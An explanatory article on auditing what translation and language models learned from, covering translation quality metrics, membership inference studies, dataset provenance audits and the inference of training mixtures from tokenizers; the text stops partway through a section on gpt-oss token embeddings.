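# Using interpretability to audit training data and learned concepts in translation and text models

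## What is an audit of training data and concepts?

Neural language models and translation models are computer programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets these numbers by running the program over a large collection of text and adjusting them until the program predicts that text well. Nobody can read these numbers like source code, so people who depend on a model have to investigate it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing models and methods against stated requirements. An audit of training data and concepts more narrowly seeks a checkable finding about what a model learned from, what it encodes, or whether its output can be relied on.

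An invented mistranslation helps distinguish these questions. Suppose a hospital runs its German notes through a translation system. One note reads "Die Ärztin senkte die Dosis, bevor sie nach Hause ging", which means "The doctor lowered the dose before she went home." The system returns "The doctor lowered the dose to 20 mg before he went home." The English is fluent, so a reader who knows no German has no reason to doubt it. But the German contains no amount, so "to 20 mg" is a hallucination, which in translation means output with no support in the source text. The pronoun is also wrong, because "Ärztin" means a female doctor.

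To find out what the model learned from, an auditor would search its training text for, say, medicine leaflets in which an amount always follows the words "lowered the dose". To find out what it encodes, the auditor would check whether the model's internal numbers carry the feminine gender of "Ärztin". If they do, the model lost that information while producing the English pronoun; otherwise, it never encoded the gender. To judge reliability, the auditor would ask how often such errors occur and whether any check could have caught this one before a nurse acted on it. The answers to these three questions are largely independent. An auditor can find the leaflets without knowing whether they caused the error, and can flag the error without knowing where it came from.

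### What the auditor examines

The training corpus is all the text used to train a model. Parallel data, meaning texts paired with their translations, may make up all of the corpus or a tiny part of it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so "Ärztin" may become two or three tokens. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes a particular text.

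In a transformer, the design behind most current text models, the activations at each position form a list of numbers *h* that summarises the token there together with its context. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set out the last step: the model multiplies *h* by a row of weights *W* for each candidate token *y*, which gives a score *h·W_y*, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Training a standard language model means making one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

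loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

For each weight, the gradient of the loss measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. Every training step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite the gradient, so an auditor can use gradients to link an individual training text to the weights it changed. Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large corpus and then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset, so a fault can enter at either stage.

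Concepts, such as "feminine gender" or "formal tone", are properties of text that a person can name. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a pair of something the model computes with and a description that a human recognises. Tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders search the model's activations for the first part of this pair. Saying that a model "encodes" a concept can mean that an outsider can read the concept from the activations or, in a stronger sense, that the model uses it to produce its output. For example, gender could be readable from the activations for "Ärztin" (German for a female doctor) without affecting which pronoun the model produces.

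Translation systems come in two main designs. In a dedicated encoder-decoder system, an encoder turns the whole source sentence into activations, and a decoder draws on them to produce the translation token by token. Developers train such systems mainly on parallel data. A general language model has no separate encoder. It takes the instruction and the source sentence as the start of a single sequence and continues that sequence with the translation. The model's training corpus is mostly text in one language at a time, and perhaps nobody has counted how much parallel data it contains. An auditor therefore starts with a reasonable idea of where an encoder-decoder system's translation ability came from, but not a general model's.

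Many developers now tune a language model specifically for translation. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares the team's own model of this kind with general models and commercial services on four groups of translation benchmarks. The largest version of Tencent's model averaged 88.5 out of 100, against 88.0 for the general model Qwen3.8-Max and 71.1 for Microsoft Translator, with none of them reasoning at length before answering. Tencent was testing its own product on a scale it devised, but the results do suggest that general models now translate well. This would mean that an auditor more often has to examine a general model's corpus, whose contents are less clear.

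### Three meanings of "learned from"

When people say a model learned something from a text, they may mean that the text was in its training corpus. Anyone who has the corpus can settle this by searching it, once they decide how to treat near-copies.

They may instead mean that the text resembles the output. Madsen and colleagues built a search for such text into their model, Steerling-8B. For a given output, it returns the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to the output's. The researchers claim only similarity, not causation. For the hospital note, such a search might return forty leaflets containing "to 20 mg". These would give the auditor a good lead, but not proof that the leaflets caused the output.

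The strongest meaning is counterfactual: without the text, the output would have been different. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the influence of a training example *k* on a query *q* as

I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ) ]

where θ is the actual model, θ′ is the model that would have resulted from a change to example *k*, and *B* is the behaviour of interest, for instance the probability of "to 20 mg" after the German sentence. The *E* averages over chance in training. The formula has no value until the auditor fixes what *B* measures, what happens to the example (removal, or a slight change in its weight) and how training responds (a complete retraining, or one small update).

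These choices can change which training examples appear most influential. Li and colleagues tested them on a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough that they could compute exact answers. Measuring the model's raw score instead of its loss produced a significantly different ranking of the most influential examples. When they changed the assumed training response from a single update to full re-optimisation, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. This test doesn't establish how large the disagreement would be in a language model, but there too, two methods can disagree because they estimate different quantities, even if neither is wrong. Influence functions, the best-known method of this kind, estimate the answer to one version of the counterfactual question.

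A document can easily fit some of the three meanings but not others. For example, if the corpus holds five hundred near-identical leaflets, each is present and resembles the output. Removing any one of them might change nothing, even though removing all five hundred might remove the error.

### What each level of access allows

How fully an auditor can answer these questions depends on what the developer shares. Three levels of access matter most for auditing training data and concepts.

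| Access | What did it learn from? | What does it encode? | Can its output be relied on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Indirect signs, such as long passages reproduced word for word | Guesses from behaviour | Comparison of translations with sources, at any scale the auditor can afford |
| Open weights | Statistical tests on exact token probabilities; traces in the published files | Direct study of activations, and experiments that alter them | The same comparison, plus detectors that use activations |
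| Open weights and data | Direct search; estimates of influence; retraining without chosen texts | Links between a concept and the texts that teach it | Tracing of errors to training examples, and tests of a repair |

Some commercial services return token probabilities along with the text, which puts their users between the top two rows. Papers use different names for the levels of access and define them inconsistently. Casper and colleagues call access to outputs "black-box" and access to weights, activations and gradients "white-box". They count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues put training data, documentation and source code in a separate class, "outside-the-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box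 Access*, include training data in white-box access, though they note that a real investigator may have the weights without the data. Readers should therefore check whether the auditors in a "white-box audit" saw any training data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading companies' models rarely, if ever, receive training data or access to model internals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming more secretive as they compete, with partial exceptions such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek.

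Researchers disagree somewhat about how much outputs alone can show. Casper and colleagues stress that the auditor's choice of test inputs biases the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Both points hold for translation. The hospital can learn a good deal about reliability from outputs, since it can check every translation against its source, but it can learn very little from them about where "20 mg" came from.

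An auditor can also use what the developer discloses, such as a list of datasets or a model card (a short public summary of a model and its tests). Such disclosure is called transparency, whereas interpretability means inferring things from the model itself. Suppose the translation company declares that its corpus contained no medicine leaflets. It may be mistaken, because companies that collect text from the web do not always know what they have. If the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of one leaflet, the auditor can infer that the leaflet was in the corpus, though this may also be mistaken. The auditor can then test the declaration and the inference against each other.

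### How people measure translation quality

Human annotation is the standard against which all other methods are judged. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each faulty stretch of text with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Under the simpler Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark spans and severities, then set a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". An MQM annotator would surely mark "to 20 mg" as major. The wrong pronoun could be marked minor or major, so the sentence would score −6 or −10 depending on the annotator.

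That spread is typical. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how well human annotators agreed on where the errors were in data from the 2023 round of WMT, the annual machine translation competition. Agreement was only 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when an overlap of a single character counted as a match.

BLEU, the oldest automatic measure still in wide use, compares a translation with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of the output's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short. Against the reference "The doctor lowered the dose before she went home.", the hospital's mistranslation matches on 9 of 13 words (counting the full stop as a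 word), 6 of 12 pairs, 4 of 11 triples and 2 of 10 quadruples, for a BLEU score of about 40 out of 100. The correct translation "Before going home, the doctor reduced the dosage." shares no three-word sequence with the reference and would score far lower.

COMET belongs to a later family of learned metrics, which are neural networks fine-tuned on human ratings. COMET-22 takes the source, the translation and the reference and predicts the rating a person would give. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025) trained Google's MetricX-25 in a similar way to predict both MQM and ESA scores.

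The hospital has no reference translations, so it needs quality estimation, which *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) describes as assessing a translation without a reference. One of the paper's English–Malayalam examples is a sentence about a tax that would make air-conditioned and first-class rail travel more expensive. The translation left out those two categories, so the tax appeared to raise the price of all train tickets. An omission like this is as hard to notice in fluent text as a hallucination, which adds content instead of dropping it.

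Lavie and colleagues tested how well 48 automatic raters agreed with human scores in the 2025 competition. For judging which of two systems translates better, agreement was 0.849 for a prompted GPT-4.1, 0.770 for BLEU, 0.709 for COMET-22 and 0.526 for CometKiwi, a quality estimation metric related to COMET. The order changed on single passages, where BLEU got 0.543, GPT-4.1 0.489 and CometKiwi 0.484. A control that used only the translation, with no source or reference, got 0.494, above both GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi. This is awkward for an auditor of individual translations, because a rater without the source cannot detect that "20 mg" was invented.

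Language models look better as judges in the 2026 competition. In the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without references, scored 0.736 on single passages and COMET-22 scored 0.610. However, the organisers used a different agreement statistic, and the references had also changed. WMT (2026) announced that they would consist of machine output that humans had corrected or software had selected.

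A model used as a judge may favour its own outputs or those of related models. Tencent's team used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as one of two judges, and that model's reasoning mode scored highest, with 94.1. When a judge from another company scored the same benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 led and DeepSeek came fourth among the reasoning models. The gaps at the top were small, and the change of order does not prove favouritism, but an auditor would want a judge unrelated to any of the models being tested.

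### How a detector is scored

A detector flags individual outputs, for instance with the warning "this translation contains a hallucination". Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hospital translations contain a hallucination, and that a detector flags 80 translations, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 50%. Its recall, the share of hallucinations that it catches, is 80%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.62. Researchers also apply F1 to the exact characters that a detector marks as faulty, which is a much harder task. Almaghout and colleagues note that the best automatic systems in the 2025 competition reached 9 to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators.

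Most detectors give each translation a suspicion score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a translation is flagged. The ROC curve plots the share of bad translations flagged against the share of good ones flagged by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen bad translation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

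Precision depends on how common the faults are, but the area under the curve does not. The detector above wrongly flags 40 of the 950 good translations, about 4%. If only 10 translations in 1,000 contained a hallucination, the same detector at the same threshold would catch 8 of them and raise about 42 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 50% to 16%, while the area under the curve would stay the same. Even if a detector has an excellent area under the curve, a hospital has to find out how common hallucinations are in translations of its own notes before it can tell how many of the warnings will be worth a translator's time.

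## Can an auditor tell whether a given text was in the training data?

If the developer has published the training corpus, an auditor can search it, although the size of modern corpora makes this difficult. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds where parts of the model's answers occur word for word in that corpus. Tracing an answer of average length, about 450 tokens, takes 4.5 seconds.

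The speed comes from an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the places that read "lowered the dose" are therefore adjacent, and OLMoTrace can find them by halving the list about forty times. It first finds the longest stretches of the answer that match text in the corpus. It keeps about one stretch for every twenty tokens of the answer, choosing those that are long and contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the question and the answer.

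For the hospital's mistranslation, OLMoTrace might highlight "lowered the dose to 20 mg" and show ten medicine leaflets. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat such documents as causes of the output, or as evidence that it is true. The documents are only leads, like the passages Steerling-8B retrieves, and the model might have produced the same words without them. The ranking doesn't solve this problem because it only measures whether a document is on topic. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

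Translation adds another difficulty because the tool searches for matches to the English output and uses the German note only to rank them. If a badly aligned pair of texts had taught the model to mistranslate "senkte die Dosis", the search would find that pair only if its English half shared wording with the output.

A text may be in the training data even if a search finds no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports a test of OLMoTrace (2026) on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 points behind on a percentage measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared. Leaflets that differ only in the name of the drug could cause the same problem.

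### How membership inference works

Most companies keep their corpora private, so auditors have to judge from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data. This is called membership inference. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic method, in which the auditor scores the text and compares the score with a threshold.

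Suppose an auditor suspects that a model was trained on a certain leaflet, and can see the model's token probabilities. The auditor runs the leaflet through the model and gets a loss of 1.6. The loss is low when the model gives the leaflet's tokens high probabilities. The auditor then calculates the loss for 1,000 similar leaflets that were certainly not in the training data, and only ten of them score below 1.8. If the auditor flags every leaflet with a loss below 1.8, the suspected leaflet is flagged, and so are about 1% of similar leaflets that were not in the training data.

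However, some texts are easy for any model. "Keep out of the reach of children" will get a low loss whether or not the model has seen that particular leaflet. Duan and colleagues compare the plain loss *L(x)* of a text *x* with four scores that try to correct for this:

- *L(x) − L_ref(x)*, where the second term is the loss under another model, ideally one that has not seen the text
- *L(x) / zlib(x)*, where the divisor is the size of the text after a standard program has compressed it
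- *L(x)* minus the average loss of slightly altered copies of the text
- the average of −log *p* over only the least likely tokens, for instance the bottom 20%

### A test on translation systems

A translation service often returns only the translation. Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019) investigated whether that is enough to tell if a sentence pair was in the training data, in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They describe their experiment with three characters. Alice trains a German–English translation system on 10.1 million sentence pairs. Bob wants to know whether particular pairs were among them. Carol, the referee, hands out the data and marks Bob's answers.

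Carol gives Bob 5.55 million of Alice's pairs, since much parallel data is public and a real auditor would have some of it. The rest includes a large collection called ParaCrawl, which stands in for Alice's private data. Carol then tests Bob on 50,000 other pairs. Half come from Alice's training data, and half come from the same five sources but were not used in training. Bob may send each German sentence to Alice's system once, and he compares its translation with his reference translation.

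Bob doesn't know how Alice's system behaves on sentences it has trained on, so he builds imitations of it, called shadow models, whose behavior on such sentences he can observe. He trains ten translation systems on his own data, each time including one set of sentences and leaving out another. He then translates both sets with each system and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's inputs are each translation's BLEU score and the four shares of matching word sequences used to compute it. Bob hopes that a system's translations are closer to the reference for sentence pairs it has trained on. He tries five kinds of classifier, training them on output from six of the shadow models and checking them on output from the other four.

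| What Bob classified | Whose system | Accuracy across the five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from the training sources | Alice's | 49.9–50.4% |
| Single sentences from other sources | Alice's | 43–100% |
| Single sentences with words new to the system | Bob's shadow models | 49–100% |
| Groups of 500 sentences | Bob's shadow models | 62.5–70% |
| Groups of 500 sentences | Alice's | 50–52% |
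| Groups of 500, corrected for quality | Alice's | 50–61% |

On ordinary single sentences, Bob did no better than chance. Most of his classifiers could barely separate members from non-members even among the examples they had trained on, which suggests that the translations held too little information about membership. Adding the translation system's confidence score or a quality estimate did not help. BERT, a pretrained language model that he used as a classifier, also scored 50%. A good system often comes close to the reference translation on sentences it has never seen, so a close match is weak evidence that a sentence was in the training data.

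The high figures for unusual sentences are less impressive than they look, because Alice's system had trained on none of the other sources, which included European Medicines Agency documents, film subtitles and the Koran. The right answer was therefore always "no", and one classifier scored 100% by answering "no" to everything. The same is true of the sentences with new words. Three of the other classifiers did seem to pick up on the odd translations these sentences received. But the experiment included no unusual sentences that Alice had used, which are the ones the owner of an unusual text would want to detect.

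Pooling sentences helped more, because a difference too small to notice in one sentence can show up across 500. Bob succeeded on his shadow models but failed at first on Alice's system. Hers was better than his, with a BLEU score of 42.6 against 38.6, and his classifiers treated the higher quality as a sign of membership. After he subtracted the difference, two of the five reached 59% and 61%. Hisamoto and colleagues call their results on groups the first strong general result for Bob. I would be more cautious than that

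Carol's 50,000 pairs make only 100 groups, and guessing would get at least 61 of them right about one time in fifty. With five classifiers, one score that high is not very surprising.

The accuracy an auditor needs depends on the purpose. Hisamoto and colleagues suggest that the organisers of a translation competition might want more than 60% before checking by hand whether an entrant trained on the test set. A company that promises its clients privacy might need more than 90%.

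### Why large language models are harder to test

Open language models provide token probabilities, which contain more information than a bare translation, but the five scores still did little better than guessing on most kinds of text when Duan and colleagues tried them on the Pythia models. These models have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a public corpus. Duan and colleagues took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its held-out portion, so that the two groups were alike. For the largest model, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing) was 0.513 with the plain loss and 0.558 with the best of the other scores. Only code from GitHub gave values above 0.6.

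Pretraining texts are hard to identify partly because developers usually go through the corpus about once, so each text has a single small effect on the weights among billions of others. When Duan and colleagues tested models that had gone through the same data several times, the membership scores worked better with each additional pass. An auditor may therefore have a better chance with fine-tuning data, which developers often repeat.

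The line between members and non-members is also blurred. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the held-out GitHub data. When the researchers changed a few words in a training text, it tended to score as a non-member. The text's owner would probably still object to a near-copy, so a strict yes-or-no definition of membership misses part of what owners care about. Published weights sometimes offer other evidence, such as the rare tokens in OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

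### When the comparison texts differ

Earlier studies had reported much better results, often on a test set called WikiMIA, which treats Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as members of the training data and later articles as non-members. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) replaced the members with older Wikipedia articles that the model had never trained on. The membership tests still separated these from the newer articles, which means the tests had been detecting the age of the text.

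If the member and non-member texts are badly matched, a classifier can tell them apart without consulting the model. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the release of the models they were testing, and a classifier that only counted words found strong differences between supposed members and non-members in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) gives two causes besides date. Researchers rarely manage to collect new texts in exactly the same way as the original corpus, and two groups that match on average can still differ in their most unusual texts. Changing the dates doesn't solve the problem. WikiMIA-24, a later version of WikiMIA, only moves the cutoff date, so *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) expects it to have the same flaw.

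An auditor who compared leaflets from 2019 with leaflets from 2026 would run into this problem, because the names of new drugs would raise the model's loss on the later ones. An easy precaution is to train a word-counting classifier on the two groups. If the classifier can separate them, a difference in loss is not good evidence that a leaflet was in the training data.

### The O'Reilly books and GPT-4o

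*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) reported signs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned from paywalled books published by O'Reilly Media. Its argument also relies on comparing older and newer texts, so the objection about dates applies to it.

Their method, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers give the model a passage of about 120 words from a named book, along with three paraphrases written by another language model, and ask it to pick the original. They put the four options in all 24 possible orders and record how often the model is right. A high score alone is weak evidence that a book was in the training data, because GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even in books published after its training data ended in October 2023. The test is therefore whether it did better on older books.

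Rosenblat and colleagues averaged the scores for each book and compared 19 older books with five newer ones. On paywalled text, the area under the curve was 0.82 for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.96) and 0.56 for the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which has the same training cutoff.

The quiz partly addresses the objection about dates. All four options cover the same subject and contain the same names, so a new topic should not make any one of them stand out. GPT-4o Mini's poor result is also evidence against an effect of date, but only weak evidence, because a smaller model may memorise less. A more direct test used false cutoff dates. If gradual changes in writing explained the result, an earlier dividing date should have separated the books about as well as the real one. For single passages, the earlier dates gave values of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.635 for the real date.

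However, some false dates after the real cutoff gave even higher values. The researchers looked into this and found that early drafts of two of the five newer books had been partly available before the cutoff. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the study understates the effect. But that leaves only three newer books with no known earlier release, and three books could easily differ from the other 19 for reasons unrelated to training. When the researchers shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" at random, only 1.4% of the shuffles matched GPT-4o's result. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this test can't rule out a difference in subject or style.

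The evidence about the paywall is weaker. GPT-4o's value was 0.82 on paywalled text and 0.64 on free previews, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared passages just before and just after the paywall. Text from the books could also have entered the training data through quotations online or through LibGen, a pirate library that held all of them. The paper discloses that Tim O'Reilly, one of its authors, runs the publisher and that the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. The study gives fairly good reason to suspect that GPT-4o was trained on text from several of the older books, but it doesn't establish how OpenAI obtained that text and couldn't settle a dispute over any single title.

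### Testing for a whole dataset

GPT-4o's result was much clearer for whole books than for single passages, just as Bob did better with groups of sentences. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of an entire dataset. Its method, the Distribution Provenance Audit, tests whether a developer fine-tuned a model on data from a particular source.

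They assume that the data's owner sees only the model's outputs and that the developer is uncooperative and claims to have used some other dataset. The developer may have trained on a part of the data that the owner cannot identify, paraphrased the data before training, or used distillation, which means training one model on the data and then using that model to teach the one it releases. In one test case, the data are patients' conversations with doctors on a medical website, and the developer claims to have used conversations generated by ChatGPT.

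The auditor begins by collecting about 2,000 outputs from the model, starting with blank questions or common phrases such as "however" as prompts. The auditor avoids prompts from the owner's data because a model that was never trained on that data might still imitate their style and be wrongly flagged. Software then creates new prompts by converting some of the outputs into lists of numbers, altering the numbers slightly and converting them back into text.

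Next, the auditor compares the outputs with a sample of the owner's data. Each word *w* gets a relevance score

r(w) = √f(w) · log( f(w) / g(w) )

where *f* is the word's frequency in the collection and *g* its frequency in general language. In court judgments from Delaware, "Delaware" scores highly. The similarity of the two collections is then

similarity = m / exp(kγ)

Here *m* measures how closely the collections agree in meaning, with more weight on texts full of relevant words, γ measures how differently the relevance scores are spread in the two collections, and *k* is a constant. Similarity in meaning alone would not distinguish two medical datasets from different sources, and word overlap alone would miss a paraphrase. Finally, the auditor repeats the calculation on many random resamples of both collections to get a 95% confidence interval. If the lower end of the interval is above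 0.5, the auditor reports evidence of use, and otherwise reports insufficient evidence.

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 2.8 to 8 billion weights on medical and legal data. The similarity was at least 0.525 for data from the true source, even after paraphrasing or distillation, and at most 0.481 for the decoy datasets. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano on 3,000 medical texts, the gap was wider, with similarity above 0.76 for the true source and about 0.42 for the decoy. Over a range of thresholds that worked well, the audit detected an average of 95.62% of true cases and falsely flagged 4.38% of the others.

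These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same few datasets. Even if the rates are accurate, nearly half of the positive results would be false alarms in a group of suspected models where only one in twenty had used the data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence weakens when two datasets are too alike, or when the developer mixes a small amount of the owner's data into a much larger collection. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show that the method would work on a pretraining corpus.

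A positive result can also point to a publisher's leaflets as a whole without showing that any particular leaflet was in the training data. The audit gave similar results when the owner's sample and the training data were separate parts of the same source. This makes it useful against a developer who took only part of a source.

The method would need changes before the hospital could use it. A blank question gives a dedicated translation system nothing to translate. If the auditor supplied German sentences instead, their subject and style could bring back the bias that neutral prompts avoid.

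## What do a model's published files reveal about its training mixture?

Membership inference tests for particular texts or datasets. An auditor may also want to know the training mixture, meaning the share of the corpus in each language or kind of text. If only 1% of a general model's corpus is German, for example, the hospital has reason to check the model's German more carefully. Developers seldom publish the mixture, but they often publish files that depend on it, mainly the tokenizer and the weights.

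### How a tokenizer records its training data

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Most language models use a byte-pair tokenizer, which the developer builds from a sample of text. Software splits the sample into words and the words into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "t" followed by "h" is the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later round may join "th" and "e" to make "the".

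The tokenizer file usually lists these merges in the order they were learned, because the tokenizer applies them to new text in the same order. The list therefore shows which pair was most frequent at each step. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

An invented example shows how the order limits the possible mixtures. Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and German text only. Out of every 1,000 pairs, "th" accounts for 10 in English and 2 in German, and "ch" for 3 in English and 12 in German. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" must have been at least as frequent as "ch" in the whole sample. With *e* as the English share,

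10e + 2(1 − e) ≥ 3e + 12(1 − e)

This simplifies to 17e ≥ 10, so the English share is at least 10/17, or about 59%.

The next merge can set an upper limit on the English share. Suppose it was "ch", chosen ahead of "ou", and that "ou" accounts for 8 pairs per 1,000 in English and 1 in German. Then 3e + 12(1 − e) ≥ 8e + (1 − e), so the English share is at most 11/16, or about 69%. Together, the two merges narrow the share to a range of ten percentage points, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges.

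### Solving for the whole mixture

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, extended this reasoning to more than a hundred categories at once. The auditor needs sample text from each category, such as a language. The auditor applies the tokenizer's merges to the samples one at a time and counts the pairs before each merge. Let α_i be the unknown share of category *i*, and c_i(p, t) the frequency of pair *p* in that category just before merge *t*. If the tokenizer merged pair *m* at that step, then

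Σ α_i c_i(m, t) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(p, t) for every other pair p

The shares must also be at least zero and add up to 1. Together these conditions form a linear program, which existing software can solve.

The auditor's samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow each inequality to be violated by some amount, and the program finds the shares that minimize the total violation. There can be tens of billions of inequalities, so the software starts with a few and adds only those that its current solution violates. Easy cases take a few minutes, and commercial tokenizers take up to a day.

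The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from random mixtures with known proportions, 100 for each kind of mixture. They compared the method with random guessing and two simpler methods. One estimates a language's share from how few tokens the tokenizer needs for text in that language, and the other from how many tokens in the vocabulary are typical of that language. The table shows their results converted to typical errors in percentage points.

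| Known mixture | Random guess | Better of the two simpler methods | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 12 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 12 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 10 natural languages, with samples from a different source | 12 | not reported | 1.7 |

Languages are easy to separate because they have different words, but English books and web pages share most of their vocabulary, so their pair frequencies differ only slightly. The last row is probably the best guide to what an auditor can expect in practice. For that test, the researchers built the tokenizers from web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, and the error grew about a hundredfold. It was still small enough for an auditor to distinguish a corpus that is 5% German from one that is 20% German.

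### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Companies often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model private, so customers can work out how many tokens they will pay for. Hayase and colleagues used published tokenizers to estimate mixtures of 111 languages besides English, four kinds of English text, and code.

| Tokenizer | Estimated mixture | Developer's account of the model's data |
|---|---|---|
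| GPT-2 | 99.1% English, including 15.4% books | English web pages linked from Reddit |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English, 7.4% books | More multilingual than earlier models |
| Llama | 23.1% books, 11.3% web pages | 4.5% books, 82% web pages |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 48.5% non-English, 30.2% code | Over 5% non-English |
| The first Claude | 57.5% code, 3.7% non-English | Very little |

The estimated language shares mostly match what the developers said. Meta listed 20 languages for the Wikipedia part of Llama's data, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, and the estimates for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi were 0.0%. Non-English text makes up an estimated 3.2% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39.0% for GPT-4o's, although German accounts for only 1.8%.

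Error may partly explain the surprising figures for books, since different kinds of English text are the hardest to tell apart. Llama's tokenizer also starts from characters instead of bytes, which raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 0.9 points in a test on languages. But neither problem seems large enough to turn a true share of 4.5% into an estimate of 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different selection of text, with more books in it.

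A tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's because developers build the tokenizer first and may want it to suit later models too. Developers also copy tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer uses the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 of its own, so the estimate in the table covers only the additions. The Allen Institute's first OLMo models used a tokenizer that another group had made for GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model, so an estimate for that tokenizer would describe the other group's choices.

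A tokenizer also reveals nothing about parallel data. Merges stay within single words, so a German page and its English translation affect the counts in the same way as two unrelated pages containing the same words. The hospital's auditor could learn that 2% of a tokenizer's sample was German, but not whether any of that German came with a translation.

Developers who want to prevent this kind of inference could withhold the merge list. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) tested Qwen-2-7B-Instruct without its merge list, cutting the input into tokens using only the vocabulary, for instance by repeatedly taking the longest token that fits. The model's performance on exam questions, translation and open-ended writing barely changed. Randomly shuffling the merges did more damage, lowering the COMET score for German–English translation from 0.502 to 0.478. Withholding the list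 would not be enough if the developer numbered the tokens in the order of their creation, since anyone could then reconstruct the merges from the vocabulary, as Hayase and colleagues show.

### Odd tokens in gpt-oss

The weights contain a row of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which the model looks up whenever the token occurs. The norm of an embedding is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-5, whose weights are private, so an auditor can use the gpt-oss embeddings to look for odd tokens and then test those tokens on GPT-5.

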